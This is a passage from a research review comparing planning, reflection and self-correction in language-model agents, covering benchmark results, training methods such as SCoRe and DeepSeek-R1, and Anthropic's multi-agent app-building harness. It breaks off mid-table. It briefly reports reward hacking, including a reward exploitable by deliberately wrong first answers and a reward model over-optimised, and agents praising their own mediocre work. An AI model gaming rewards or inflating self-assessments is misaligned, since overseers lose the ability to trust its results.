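
In Miller's experiment, language models did both the planning and the reviewing. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, went to the other extreme and wrote both as ordinary program code. Their agent played a version of Battleship in which it had 40 shots to hit 14 ship cells on an 8 × 8 board. It could also ask up to 15 questions about where the ships were, and some of what it observed was wrong. They added four layers, one at a time:

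1. Belief tracking maintains 500 possible layouts of the ships and fires at the likeliest cell.
2. Planning simulates each possible shot or question one step ahead and picks the one that should narrow down the layouts most.
3. Reflection changes the strategy when the agent's predictions keep turning out badly.
4. Revision by a model uses the same trigger, but a small language model, gemma4:e4b, writes the change of strategy.

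The program triggers reflection based on its confidence, *c* = 1 − ½(*e*₁ + *e*₂), where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are running averages of two kinds of prediction error. By default, it considers changing strategy when *c* has been below 0.72 for at least two turns and it hasn't switched recently. It switches only if a simulation shows an improvement.

| Agent | Questions per game | Games won, of 54 | 95% interval |
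|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0 | 27 (50.0%) | 37.1–62.9% |
| + planning | 11.9 | 40 (74.1%) | 61.1–83.9% |
| + reflection, switched off | 8.0 | 31 (57.4%) | 44.2–69.7% |
| + reflection, switched on | 8.0 | 30 (55.6%) | 42.4–68.0% |
| + revision by a model | 8.9 | 29 (53.7%) | 40.6–66.3% |
| gpt-5-nano, none of these layers | 12.4 | 16 (29.6%) | 19.1–42.8% |
| gpt-5-mini, none of these layers | 14.2 | 42 (77.8%) | 65.1–86.8% |

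Planning added 13 wins without querying a language model. The intervals for the first two rows overlap between 61.1% and 62.9%, although Jung and Son write that they don't. The gain is still probably real. A standard test comparing 27 wins with 40 gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, but it treats the games as independent, and they came from only 18 boards, each played three times.

Planning may not account for all of the gain. The agent with belief tracking never asked a question, while the planning agent asked about twelve per game and so had much more information. Jung and Son reply that choosing and timing the questions is the planner's job. They didn't test an agent that tracked beliefs and asked questions at random, which would have shown how much the choosing matters.

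Most of the fall from 74.1% in the table came before reflection was switched on, so it cannot be attributed to reflection. Jung and Son acknowledge that the new layer changed the policy for asking questions, and the agent asked four fewer per game. Switching reflection on then reduced wins by one. The model made revisions on only 4.3% of turns, and their effect could easily be chance. The version with these revisions won two games fewer than the version with reflection off, but it had won two more in a smaller test of 18 games.

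Reflection did change individual games. On one board, the agent with reflection changed strategy on turns 2, 12 and 15 and won, whereas without reflection it ran out of shots. On other boards, reflection led the agent to abandon a good strategy because its confidence dipped briefly. Jung and Son conclude that the trigger for reflection needs better calibration, which would be more work for whoever writes it.

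The planner in this study searched with a correct, human-written model of the game. It resembles LLM+P, where a planning program does the search, more than an agent that writes its own plan. gpt-5-mini matched it without such layers by reasoning on every turn. The much larger Llama-4-Scout, which has no reasoning training, won none of its 54 games. A strong enough reasoning model can apparently replace the human-written game model, but gpt-5-nano was not strong enough.

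### Planning and reflection written as prompts

Most builders add planning or reflection by adding text to a prompt. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of prompt on four small games from the SmartPlay benchmark. With the reflection prompt, the model commented on its play after every move. With the planner prompt, it imagined up to three moves ahead, estimated the rewards and recommended a move. In the main experiment the planner always ran with reflection, so the difference between the last two columns below shows what the planner added. The scores are medians of three runs, and higher is better.

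| Game | Model | Neither | Reflection | Reflection and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines | Llama 3 8B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| Two slot machines | Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.2 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
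| Messenger | Llama 3 8B | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Messenger | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

With the slot machines, a player only has to notice which one pays better and stay with it, but both prompts encouraged the models to keep trying the worse machine. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between rods, the prompts helped the small model and hurt the large one. In Messenger, where the player has to deliver a message while avoiding an enemy, the planner made the 70B model so cautious that it ran out of moves.

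These scores are very unstable. The 70B model's three Messenger runs with the planner ranged from −1 to 1, which is the entire scale. Mistral-Nemo-12B had a median of 1.0 in Messenger with both prompts, the maximum score, but in five further runs it reached the goal in 7.8% of episodes with both prompts and 7.0% with neither.

A follow-up with Mistral-Nemo on a two-disk Tower of Hanoi is more informative, because Wong and colleagues also ran the planner without reflection.

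| Agent | Solved | Solved when the prompt listed the legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 44% |
| Reflection | 20% | 66% |
| Planner | 26% | 52% |
| Random moves | 32% | 56% |

Planning and reflection each helped the agent, but with either one it still did worse than a player that moved at random. The random player didn't use the list of legal moves, so its rise from 32% to 56% must be chance, and the gap between planning and reflection is far too small to be meaningful. Giving the plain agent the list raised its success by 42 points, more than either prompt did. A program that knew the rules produced the list, so the list is a simple form of human-supplied structure.

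Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested planning both with and without reflection. The study ran all 32 combinations of five prompt components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Four of these combinations give a direct comparison of planning and reflection on 100 HotpotQA questions. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

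| Components | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tools and planning | 0.204 | 0.399 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Tools, planning and reflection | 0.160 | 0.404 |

For the 70B model, planning adds 0.030 if the agent has only tools but subtracts 0.037 if it already has reflection, so its effect depends on what else is in the prompt. The Shapley value can summarize a component's effect in one figure by averaging it over every order in which the components could be added. Planning and reflection can be added in two orders, so planning's value is (0.030 − 0.037)/2, or about −0.004, and reflection's is (0.072 + 0.005)/2, or about 0.039.

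Liu computed these values for the 8B model over all five components. Planning had a negative value on HotpotQA (−0.029) and on school maths (−0.057). Reflection's value was close to zero on HotpotQA (0.004) and clearly positive on maths (0.065). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the eight combinations tested on HotpotQA all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, too close together to rank.

Most of these figures come from one run. When Liu repeated the 8B test ten times, tools alone averaged 0.233, tools with planning 0.222 and tools with reflection 0.193, and only the drop with reflection was statistically reliable. The agents were also limited to four steps of 256 tokens each. Writing a plan leaves fewer of those tokens for the task itself, and planning helps little on tasks that need only four steps.

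### Criticising the plan before acting on it

Planning and reflection can also be combined by having a critic review a plan before the agent carries it out. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared this with the usual kind of reflection, which follows an attempt. They started with an agent that already writes plans, built with the open-source framework Smolagents. In their version, a critic checks each plan for three common errors: failing to verify every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading a source too superficially. The agent then revises the plan and starts work. It can replan when it gets stuck, and the critic checks each new plan too.

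The table shows how many of 165 tasks each version solved on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning.

| Version | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 76 (46.1%) | 83 (50.3%) |
| With Reflexion | 82 (49.7%) | 87 (52.7%) |
| With Self-Refine | 82 (49.7%) | 84 (50.9%) |
| With PreFlect | 96 (58.2%) | 98 (59.4%) |

On 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, PreFlect's lead was smaller. GPT-4.1 answered 83 correctly with PreFlect and 79 with Reflexion, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81 with either PreFlect or Self-Refine. PreFlect was also fairly cheap, raising the cost of the GAIA run with GPT-4.1 from $46 to $54.

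The improvement on GAIA seems to depend more on the error list than on the timing of the criticism. Without the list, GPT-4.1 still criticised its plans and replanned, but solved only 83 tasks, one more than with Reflexion. With the list and no replanning, it solved 85. Reflexion and Self-Refine did not have the list, so PreFlect had an advantage unrelated to reflecting early. Giving all three the same list would show whether the timing matters.

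Wang, Cao and colleagues built the list of planning errors from other benchmarks. They ran the agent three times on each question and kept the questions it answered correctly on some runs but not others. A language model then compared the attempts and grouped the planning errors, and the researchers removed categories that were too narrow. The agent didn't need correct answers while it worked on GAIA, but building the list required them for the earlier questions. ExpeL's practice phase has the same requirement.

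The critic flagged serious faults in 74% of plans, but nobody checked how many were real. In one published example, the criticism did help. The agent had to explain a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. After 14 steps of dead links, it planned to fetch an image of the site from a web archive. The critic pointed out that the page-reading tool couldn't return images, so the agent read the archived page's text instead, found a link to a glossary of the symbols and answered correctly. The critic could draw on 14 failed steps by then, so the example combines planning, reflection and outside feedback.

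### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement is about words. These studies use "planning" and "reflection" for things that have little in common.

| Study | Planning | Reflection | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | A larger model's advice to a coder | The larger model's bug report on a finished program | Reflection |
| Jung and Son | A program that searches one step ahead | A program that switches between prepared strategies | Planning |
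| Wong and colleagues | A model's guess about the next three moves | The model's comments on its past moves | Depends on the game and the model |
| Liu | An instruction to plan before each action | An instruction to assess each result | Reflection, on average |
| Wang, Cao and colleagues | Plans that every version wrote | Criticism of the plan or of the attempt | Criticism of the plan, with an error list |

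The models' relative strength matters a great deal when different models plan, write and review. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had many models write plans for one another on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, with long reasoning switched off where possible.

| Coder | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
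| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3% | 27.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

Plans from a much stronger model nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score, so planning first does not always hurt. But when Wang, Sun and colleagues had fourteen models work from their own plans, eight scored lower. A coder loses something by working from a plan, and the plan has to be good enough to make up for it. Miller's planner was only six points better than the coder on its own, which may not have been enough.

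Review follows a similar pattern. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review programs for 116 medium and hard problems without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 of the 33 failures and broke five correct programs. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13, as expected when a weaker model reviews a stronger one's work. Claude working alone still scored higher than Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, at about half the cost. Because the reviewer had to return a complete program, it could also ignore the draft and solve the problem again.

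GPT-5.5 improved its own programs, unlike the models in earlier failures of unaided self-correction. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it checks its first draft less thoroughly than Claude does, and it did finish in less than half the time. If so, a longer first attempt might have given the same improvement, but they didn't test one.

Many gains from pairing models look smaller when the pair is compared with its stronger member working alone, but not all do. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using a plan from GPT-5.6-Sol, scored more than seven points higher than either model alone. A second model may also find errors that the first misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, one review by the original model and one by another found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the other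 model may simply have been the better reviewer.

An older study suggests that the strength of the model matters less for reflection than for planning. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, built agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, all running on Llama 3 8B, and then replaced the model behind each module. Across nine replacement models and seven kinds of task, changing the reflection model never accounted for more than 7 points of success, while the effect of changing the planning model ranged from −20 to +18 points. Some of the agents reflected only after a failed command, and the replacement models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is only weak evidence about a strong critic that reviews everything.

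Planning and reflection also differ in the feedback available to them. A code reviewer can point to a faulty line in a finished program, while a planner has to predict where the coder will go wrong. If the loop also runs the program, the results show which errors are real. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that repairs based on actual error messages improved all seven models tested on both HumanEval and MBPP. The critic that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested received no such feedback and did no better than plain ReAct.

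How much planning or reflection can help depends on the task. Planning helps in Battleship because a well-chosen question can rule out many layouts at once. Writing a short function takes little planning, and most possible mistakes are visible in the code. In the slot-machine task, neither more planning nor more reflection could improve on counting the wins.

None of these experiments gave planning and reflection the same budget. Miller's planning version used two queries per problem, and the review version used up to three. In SmartPlay, the planner ran on every move in addition to reflection. Budgets can also differ in ways other than tokens. In Battleship, the agents with a reflection layer asked fewer questions, and Jung and Son think this made them lose games that the planning agent would have finished.

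A better comparison would test one current model with planning, reflection, both and neither, using the same token budget each time and tasks that vary in length and amount of feedback. Liu's study has the right design but used small models and very short tasks. The comparison would also need to vary who wrote each component. The planner that gained most over its baseline in an agent task was a program written by people, PreFlect's critic depended on a list derived from known answers, and Miller's reviewer did best with detailed specifications. Unless the comparison accounts for these differences, its ranking may only show which component received more human help.

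## Models trained to plan and to correct themselves

In most of the experiments so far, the harness prompted a model to plan, criticise or try again. Training can build the same behaviour into the model's weights, so that it appears without an instruction. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task and the kinds of attempt that earn more reward become more common.

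### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes how it used reinforcement learning alone to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. Each training step went roughly as follows:

```
for each of 32 questions:
    sample 16 responses from the model
    reward[i]    = 1 if the final answer of response i passes the check, otherwise 0
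    advantage[i] = (reward[i] - mean of the 16 rewards) / their standard deviation
update the weights:
    make responses with a positive advantage more likely
    make responses with a negative advantage less likely
```

The check compares the final answer with a reference answer for maths and runs a set of tests for programs. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions the model can sometimes solve.

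R1-Zero also earned a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer, but the reward didn't depend on what the reasoning contained. If responses with a plan or a second check succeed more often, training makes plans and checks more common without anyone asking for them. Training can also reinforce habits that tend to accompany right answers without helping to produce them. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

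### Why examples of corrections weren't enough

Fine-tuning on examples seems a more direct way to teach self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, then developed an alternative called SCoRe. The model answered a competition problem from the MATH benchmark, received an instruction saying its answer might contain an error, and answered again without outside feedback.

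They built the examples in two ways. STaR kept the model's own successful corrections, while Pair-SFT joined a wrong answer to a separate right answer to the same problem. A second version of each added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
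|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

None of the fine-tuned models gained more than 1.8 points from a second attempt, partly because the training examples contained the old model's mistakes and the fine-tuned models made different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the old model's answers but worse at correcting its own.

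The models also learned to change very little. When trained with right-to-right examples, the Pair-SFT model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem, even though it used the model's own mistakes. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them stayed flat. A model can earn that reward without learning to correct itself, by getting the first answer right and repeating it. On the training problems, this works just as well as correcting a wrong first answer.

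SCoRe makes correction more rewarding, in two stages:

1. The reward depends only on the second attempt, and a strong penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore still has mistakes to correct.
2. Both attempts earn a reward, and the second earns a bonus of *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With *α* = 2, for example, the two attempts together earn 3 if a wrong answer becomes right, 2 if both are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −1 if a right answer becomes wrong. The model could therefore earn the most by giving a wrong first answer and then correcting it. Its first attempts became more accurate, so it apparently didn't do this much.

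### How much SCoRe added

SCoRe raised the repair rate *c* from about 10% to 14.5% and cut the damage rate *h* from 30% to about 2%. The break-even accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *h*), rose from about 24% to 86%, mostly because the model spoiled far fewer right answers.

SCoRe's headline gain of 15.6 points measures the change in the effect of a second attempt, which lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. The gain over the original model's first answers, which were 52.6% accurate, is smaller, at 11.8 points, and 7.4 of those come from better first attempts.

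Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, a stronger baseline, reached 61.8% on the first attempt. SCoRe, with two attempts, beat it by only 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems. Removing SCoRe's first stage lowered its final accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8. These differences are also small for a test of this size.

Correction was still a good use of extra responses. Voting among 32 first attempts per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 first attempts and 16 corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

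The gain was larger in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, where a second attempt raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. The model trained with Pair-SFT was nearly as good as the one trained with SCoRe at repairing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own. This supports the explanation that a model has to practise on its own mistakes.

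### The dispute over DeepSeek's "aha moment"

SCoRe still needs a prompt that tells the model to look for an error. R1-Zero's prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, yet during training its responses grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. DeepSeek-AI reports a sudden increase in the word "wait". In one response, the model squares an equation twice, then stops, writes that this is an "aha moment" and goes back over the problem from the start. DeepSeek-AI presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself.

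Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from. They gave it 500 MATH questions and counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged it. The base model already produced a fair number of reflective responses, including one to a question about Pascal's triangle that contains the words "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking."

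Re-checking therefore didn't start with reinforcement learning, although Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that it was more frequent in R1-Zero. That fits how the training works, since it can only reinforce behaviour that already appears in some responses. The base model could have learned to re-check from its training text. DeepSeek-AI says that it didn't deliberately add model-written text to that data, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

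The growth in length is also weaker evidence of reflection than it seems. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the training formula, as they write it, divides each response's effect by its length. A wrong response ten times as long then gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training can favour long wrong answers for reasons unrelated to checking. In their tests, R1-Zero's wrong responses averaged about 8,200 characters and its right ones about 5,000, though harder questions may account for some of the difference.

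It is less clear whether the re-checking helped. Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question in a set and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. But a model may re-check mainly when an attempt is going badly, which would hide a benefit. Counting words such as "wait" and "aha" can also miss self-correction. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), one replication of the training produced complex self-correction without those phrases.

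### How often a second look changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked the answers in each response to avoid the problem of wording. They collected 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. Another model marked every line of reasoning that contained a possible final answer, and the researchers counted anything after the first such line as reflection. People checked 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of them.

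More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The checking may still have been useful despite these figures, because when most first answers are right, most good checks will confirm them. Kang and colleagues also stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer. This cut its token use by 30% but lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, increasing errors by about a quarter. When a small model picked out questions that needed more reflection, accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 3.8, and token use still fell by 24.5%.

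The definition also leaves out any check before the first answer. If a model catches a slip halfway through a calculation, the correction counts only as a better first try. Reasoning models may therefore correct themselves more than these counts suggest, but they do so much more while working than when reviewing a finished answer.

Kang and colleagues then tested what reflection in training examples teaches. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on sets of reasoning examples that stopped after one to six possible answers, with the same total number of tokens in each set. The models trained on the longest examples were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Changing the share of examples that included a real correction, from none to all, made no consistent difference to accuracy or to how often the models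 fixed a wrong answer. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that examples of corrections don't teach a model to correct itself.

Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3. Neither model had a reward like SCoRe's, which specifically rewards improvement between answers. The results would make sense if training on final answers mostly improves first answers, and a model gets better at revising a finished answer only when the reward favors revision.

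### Training a planner on synthetic plans

Planning poses a different training problem, because few examples pair requests with good plans. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models write such examples. Their web agent has a planner and an executor. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the plan is to open the list of contributors, then identify the top one and follow them.

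They made the planner's training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes requests similar to those in the benchmark's training set. A web agent attempts them, and a scoring model keeps the attempts that it judges successful.
2. GPT-4o reads each successful attempt and works backwards to a plan, matching every step to the actions that carried it out. Without the attempt, it would have to guess how the website works.
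3. GPT-4o writes 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans based on these, with no website involved.
4. The researchers look at where the planner fails on held-out tasks, and GPT-4o writes 5,000 more plans for similar cases.

The planner and the executor were separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the share of 165 tasks that each pair completed on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena.

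| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's 1,113 examples | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| + plans from successful attempts | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| + 10,000 synthetic plans | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| + 5,000 plans for weak spots | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| + a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |
| + written reasoning before plans and actions | – | 57.6% |

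The trained executor scored 13 points lower when it had to follow plans from an untrained model than when it had no planner. Planning helped only after the planner was trained on more than 10,000 synthetic plans. With the full training set, a fixed plan raised the score by 6.7 points, or 11 tasks.

Replanning after every action produced the larger gain, but that gain is harder to credit to planning, because a planner that sees the page before each action is close to a second model that recommends the next move. Replanning also uses many more queries. Erdogan and colleagues did not give the agent without a planner the written reasoning that helped the final version, so the 20-point gap between the first and last rows overstates what planning added. WebRL, an agent of the same size with no separate planner, was trained by reinforcement learning and scored 49.1%. That is higher than the trained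 planner's score with fixed plans and eight tasks short of its score with replanning.

None of the filters in this process tested whether a plan helped, but *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) describes a filter that does. Two versions of Llama 3.1, a novice and an expert at the task, each attempt the task with and without a synthetic plan, and the filter discards plans that don't help. This seems a better test than asking a model to rate the plan, because such ratings predicted success poorly in Oota and colleagues' study. It still requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

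### Learning when to plan

Replanning after every action is expensive, and it may also make an agent change course too often. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the choice as a comparison. The benefit of a new plan in context *c*ₜ is the expected improvement in future reward over keeping the old one:

*A*(*c*ₜ) = E[*V*(*c*ₜ, new plan) − *V*(*c*ₜ, old plan)]

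Replanning uses tokens and causes delay, and frequent changes of plan cause instability. An agent should replan only when the benefit outweighs these drawbacks combined. It can't compute either side exactly, so Paglieri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to decide when to replan.

The first experiments used an untrained agent on Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step also used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that always planned doubled back the most. Instructions to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, because the models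 tended to plan either always or never.

To train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, they had the 70B model play 1,024 games while planning at varied intervals. The small model first imitated these games, either with the plans or with the same actions and the plans removed. It then learned by reinforcement learning in the game. These are the scores, with the average number of output tokens in brackets:

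| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 (505) | 0.210 (10,819) |
| Imitation only | 0.286 (992) | 0.343 (1,870) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 (878) | 0.387 (1,714) |

Planning hurt the model trained only with reinforcement learning and helped the two that had first been trained on examples. The examples may have helped partly because plans gave the model more text to learn from, but the comparison is still fairly well controlled, since the actions were identical. Imitation was a necessary first step for planning but had not worked for self-correction, possibly because a plan for a game is a useful example whoever wrote it, while a correction is useful only for the mistake it corrects.

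The trained 8B model slightly outscored the best version of the 70B model while using 85% fewer tokens. But it had trained on this game and the larger model hadn't, so the result is weak evidence about planning in general.

When Paglieri and colleagues later penalized the agent for each token of its plans, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score barely changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down everything it has learned to do. Written plans still had the clear advantage that people could replace them. With plans from a person, the trained agent finished the game by mining a diamond after about 20 attempts, which no agent managed with its own plans.

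### What people supply during training

These methods removed some human work and added other work earlier on.

| Method | Tasks | Signal of success | Examples to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Maths and programming problems | Reference answers and tests | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 80,000 maths, programming, science and logic problems, plus general requests | Reference answers and tests; reward models for general requests | Reasoning that people had edited or checked |
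| Plan-and-Act | The benchmark's training set and model-written requests | A scoring model | Plans that GPT-4o derived from successful attempts |
| Learning When to Plan | The game Crafter | The game's 22 achievements | Games played by a larger model with 16 planning prompts |

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek-AI released for general use, had more human help than R1-Zero. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-AI preferred examples that included reflection and verification, and it warns that R1's lifelike reasoning mainly reflects the company's engineering choices. R1's re-checking is therefore poor evidence that such behaviour emerges without human examples, and R1-Zero provides better evidence.

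The verifier is the hardest part to replace. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. For some programming problems, a model wrote the tests. The company kept only tests that known correct programs passed, then selected those that known faulty programs failed. For general requests, it used a model trained to score helpfulness. When it trained too long on that score, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so the company used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

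People also had to design rewards that produced the intended behaviour. SCoRe needed two training stages and a reward bonus. Paglieri and colleagues first tried penalising invalid actions, long responses and frequent planning, but dropped the penalties because they often made the agent stop planning altogether.

Some of the structure that people once wrote for each task seems to have gone. DeepSeek-R1 does worse when its prompt includes worked examples, which ReAct depended on, and DeepSeek-AI advises users to describe the problem and the output format instead. Some coding models have learned a standard workflow, and gpt-5-mini played Battleship about as well as an agent with a human-written planner. In these cases the model now decides the order of the work.

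The standard of correctness is applied during training instead. This can still save a great deal of work, because a reference answer that someone wrote once can improve the model's performance on many later problems. But it doesn't check the model's answers to those problems. R1-Zero learned from a program that had the right answers, which a user with a new question doesn't have. SCoRe's model was still wrong on 35.6% of the test problems after its second attempt, with nothing to show which ones.

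It is also unclear how much an explicit plan adds once a model has learned to reason at length. Paglieri and colleagues tested planning prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with its reasoning switched off. Even so, constant planning lowered its score in Crafter, partly because the model confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for reasoning. Erdogan and colleagues trained their system on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and reached 54.9% on WebArena-Lite, but they didn't run it without the planner. Comparing such a model with and without a written plan, with its reasoning on and the same number of tokens, would show whether the plan still helps.

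## Long-running agents: scaffolding removed, kept or written by the model

Most of the tasks discussed so far were small, such as solving a maths problem, playing a household game or fixing a bug. Building a whole application takes an agent hours, and there is usually no ready-made test for when the work is done. Engineers who build agents for such jobs have to decide how much structure to put around the model, and the right amount can change with each new model.

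### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by one of its developers, Rajasekaran, of a harness that builds web applications from a request of one to four sentences. In earlier versions, the model lost track of the task as the context window filled up, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early near the limit. Agents in those versions also praised their own work when it was plainly mediocre. Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

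The harness has three agents:

- The planner expands the request into a full product specification. Its instructions tell it to be ambitious about scope and to leave out technical detail, because a wrong detail would affect everything built on it.
- The generator writes the code in "sprints", one feature at a time.
- The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser, reports bugs and grades each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.

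```
spec = planner(request)
for each feature in spec:
    contract = what generator and evaluator agree "done" will mean
    repeat:
        generator builds or repairs the feature
        scores, bugs = evaluator(running application, contract, criteria)
        if every score reaches its threshold: go to the next feature
```

The contract turns a deliberately vague specification into criteria the evaluator can test. The contract for one sprint, which covered a level editor, had 27 criteria.

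Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5 in one sentence to build a program for making retro video games, once with this harness and once as a single agent. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to any input. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a character could sink into a platform and one wall was too high to jump over.

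The difference is real, but it is hard to say what caused it. The harness run cost about 22 times as much, and nobody tried spending $200 on the single agent, for example by running it 22 times and keeping the best result. The two runs were also building different products, since the planner had expanded one sentence into a list of 16 features. The single agent's failure came from a broken connection between two parts of the code, which it might have found if it had been told to play the game before finishing.

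### Taking the harness apart

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. A drastic cut made the results worse without showing which parts mattered, so Rajasekaran next tried removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work.

| Part | With earlier models | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets (a fresh agent takes over from written notes) | Essential for Sonnet 4.5, dropped with Opus 4.5 | Not used |
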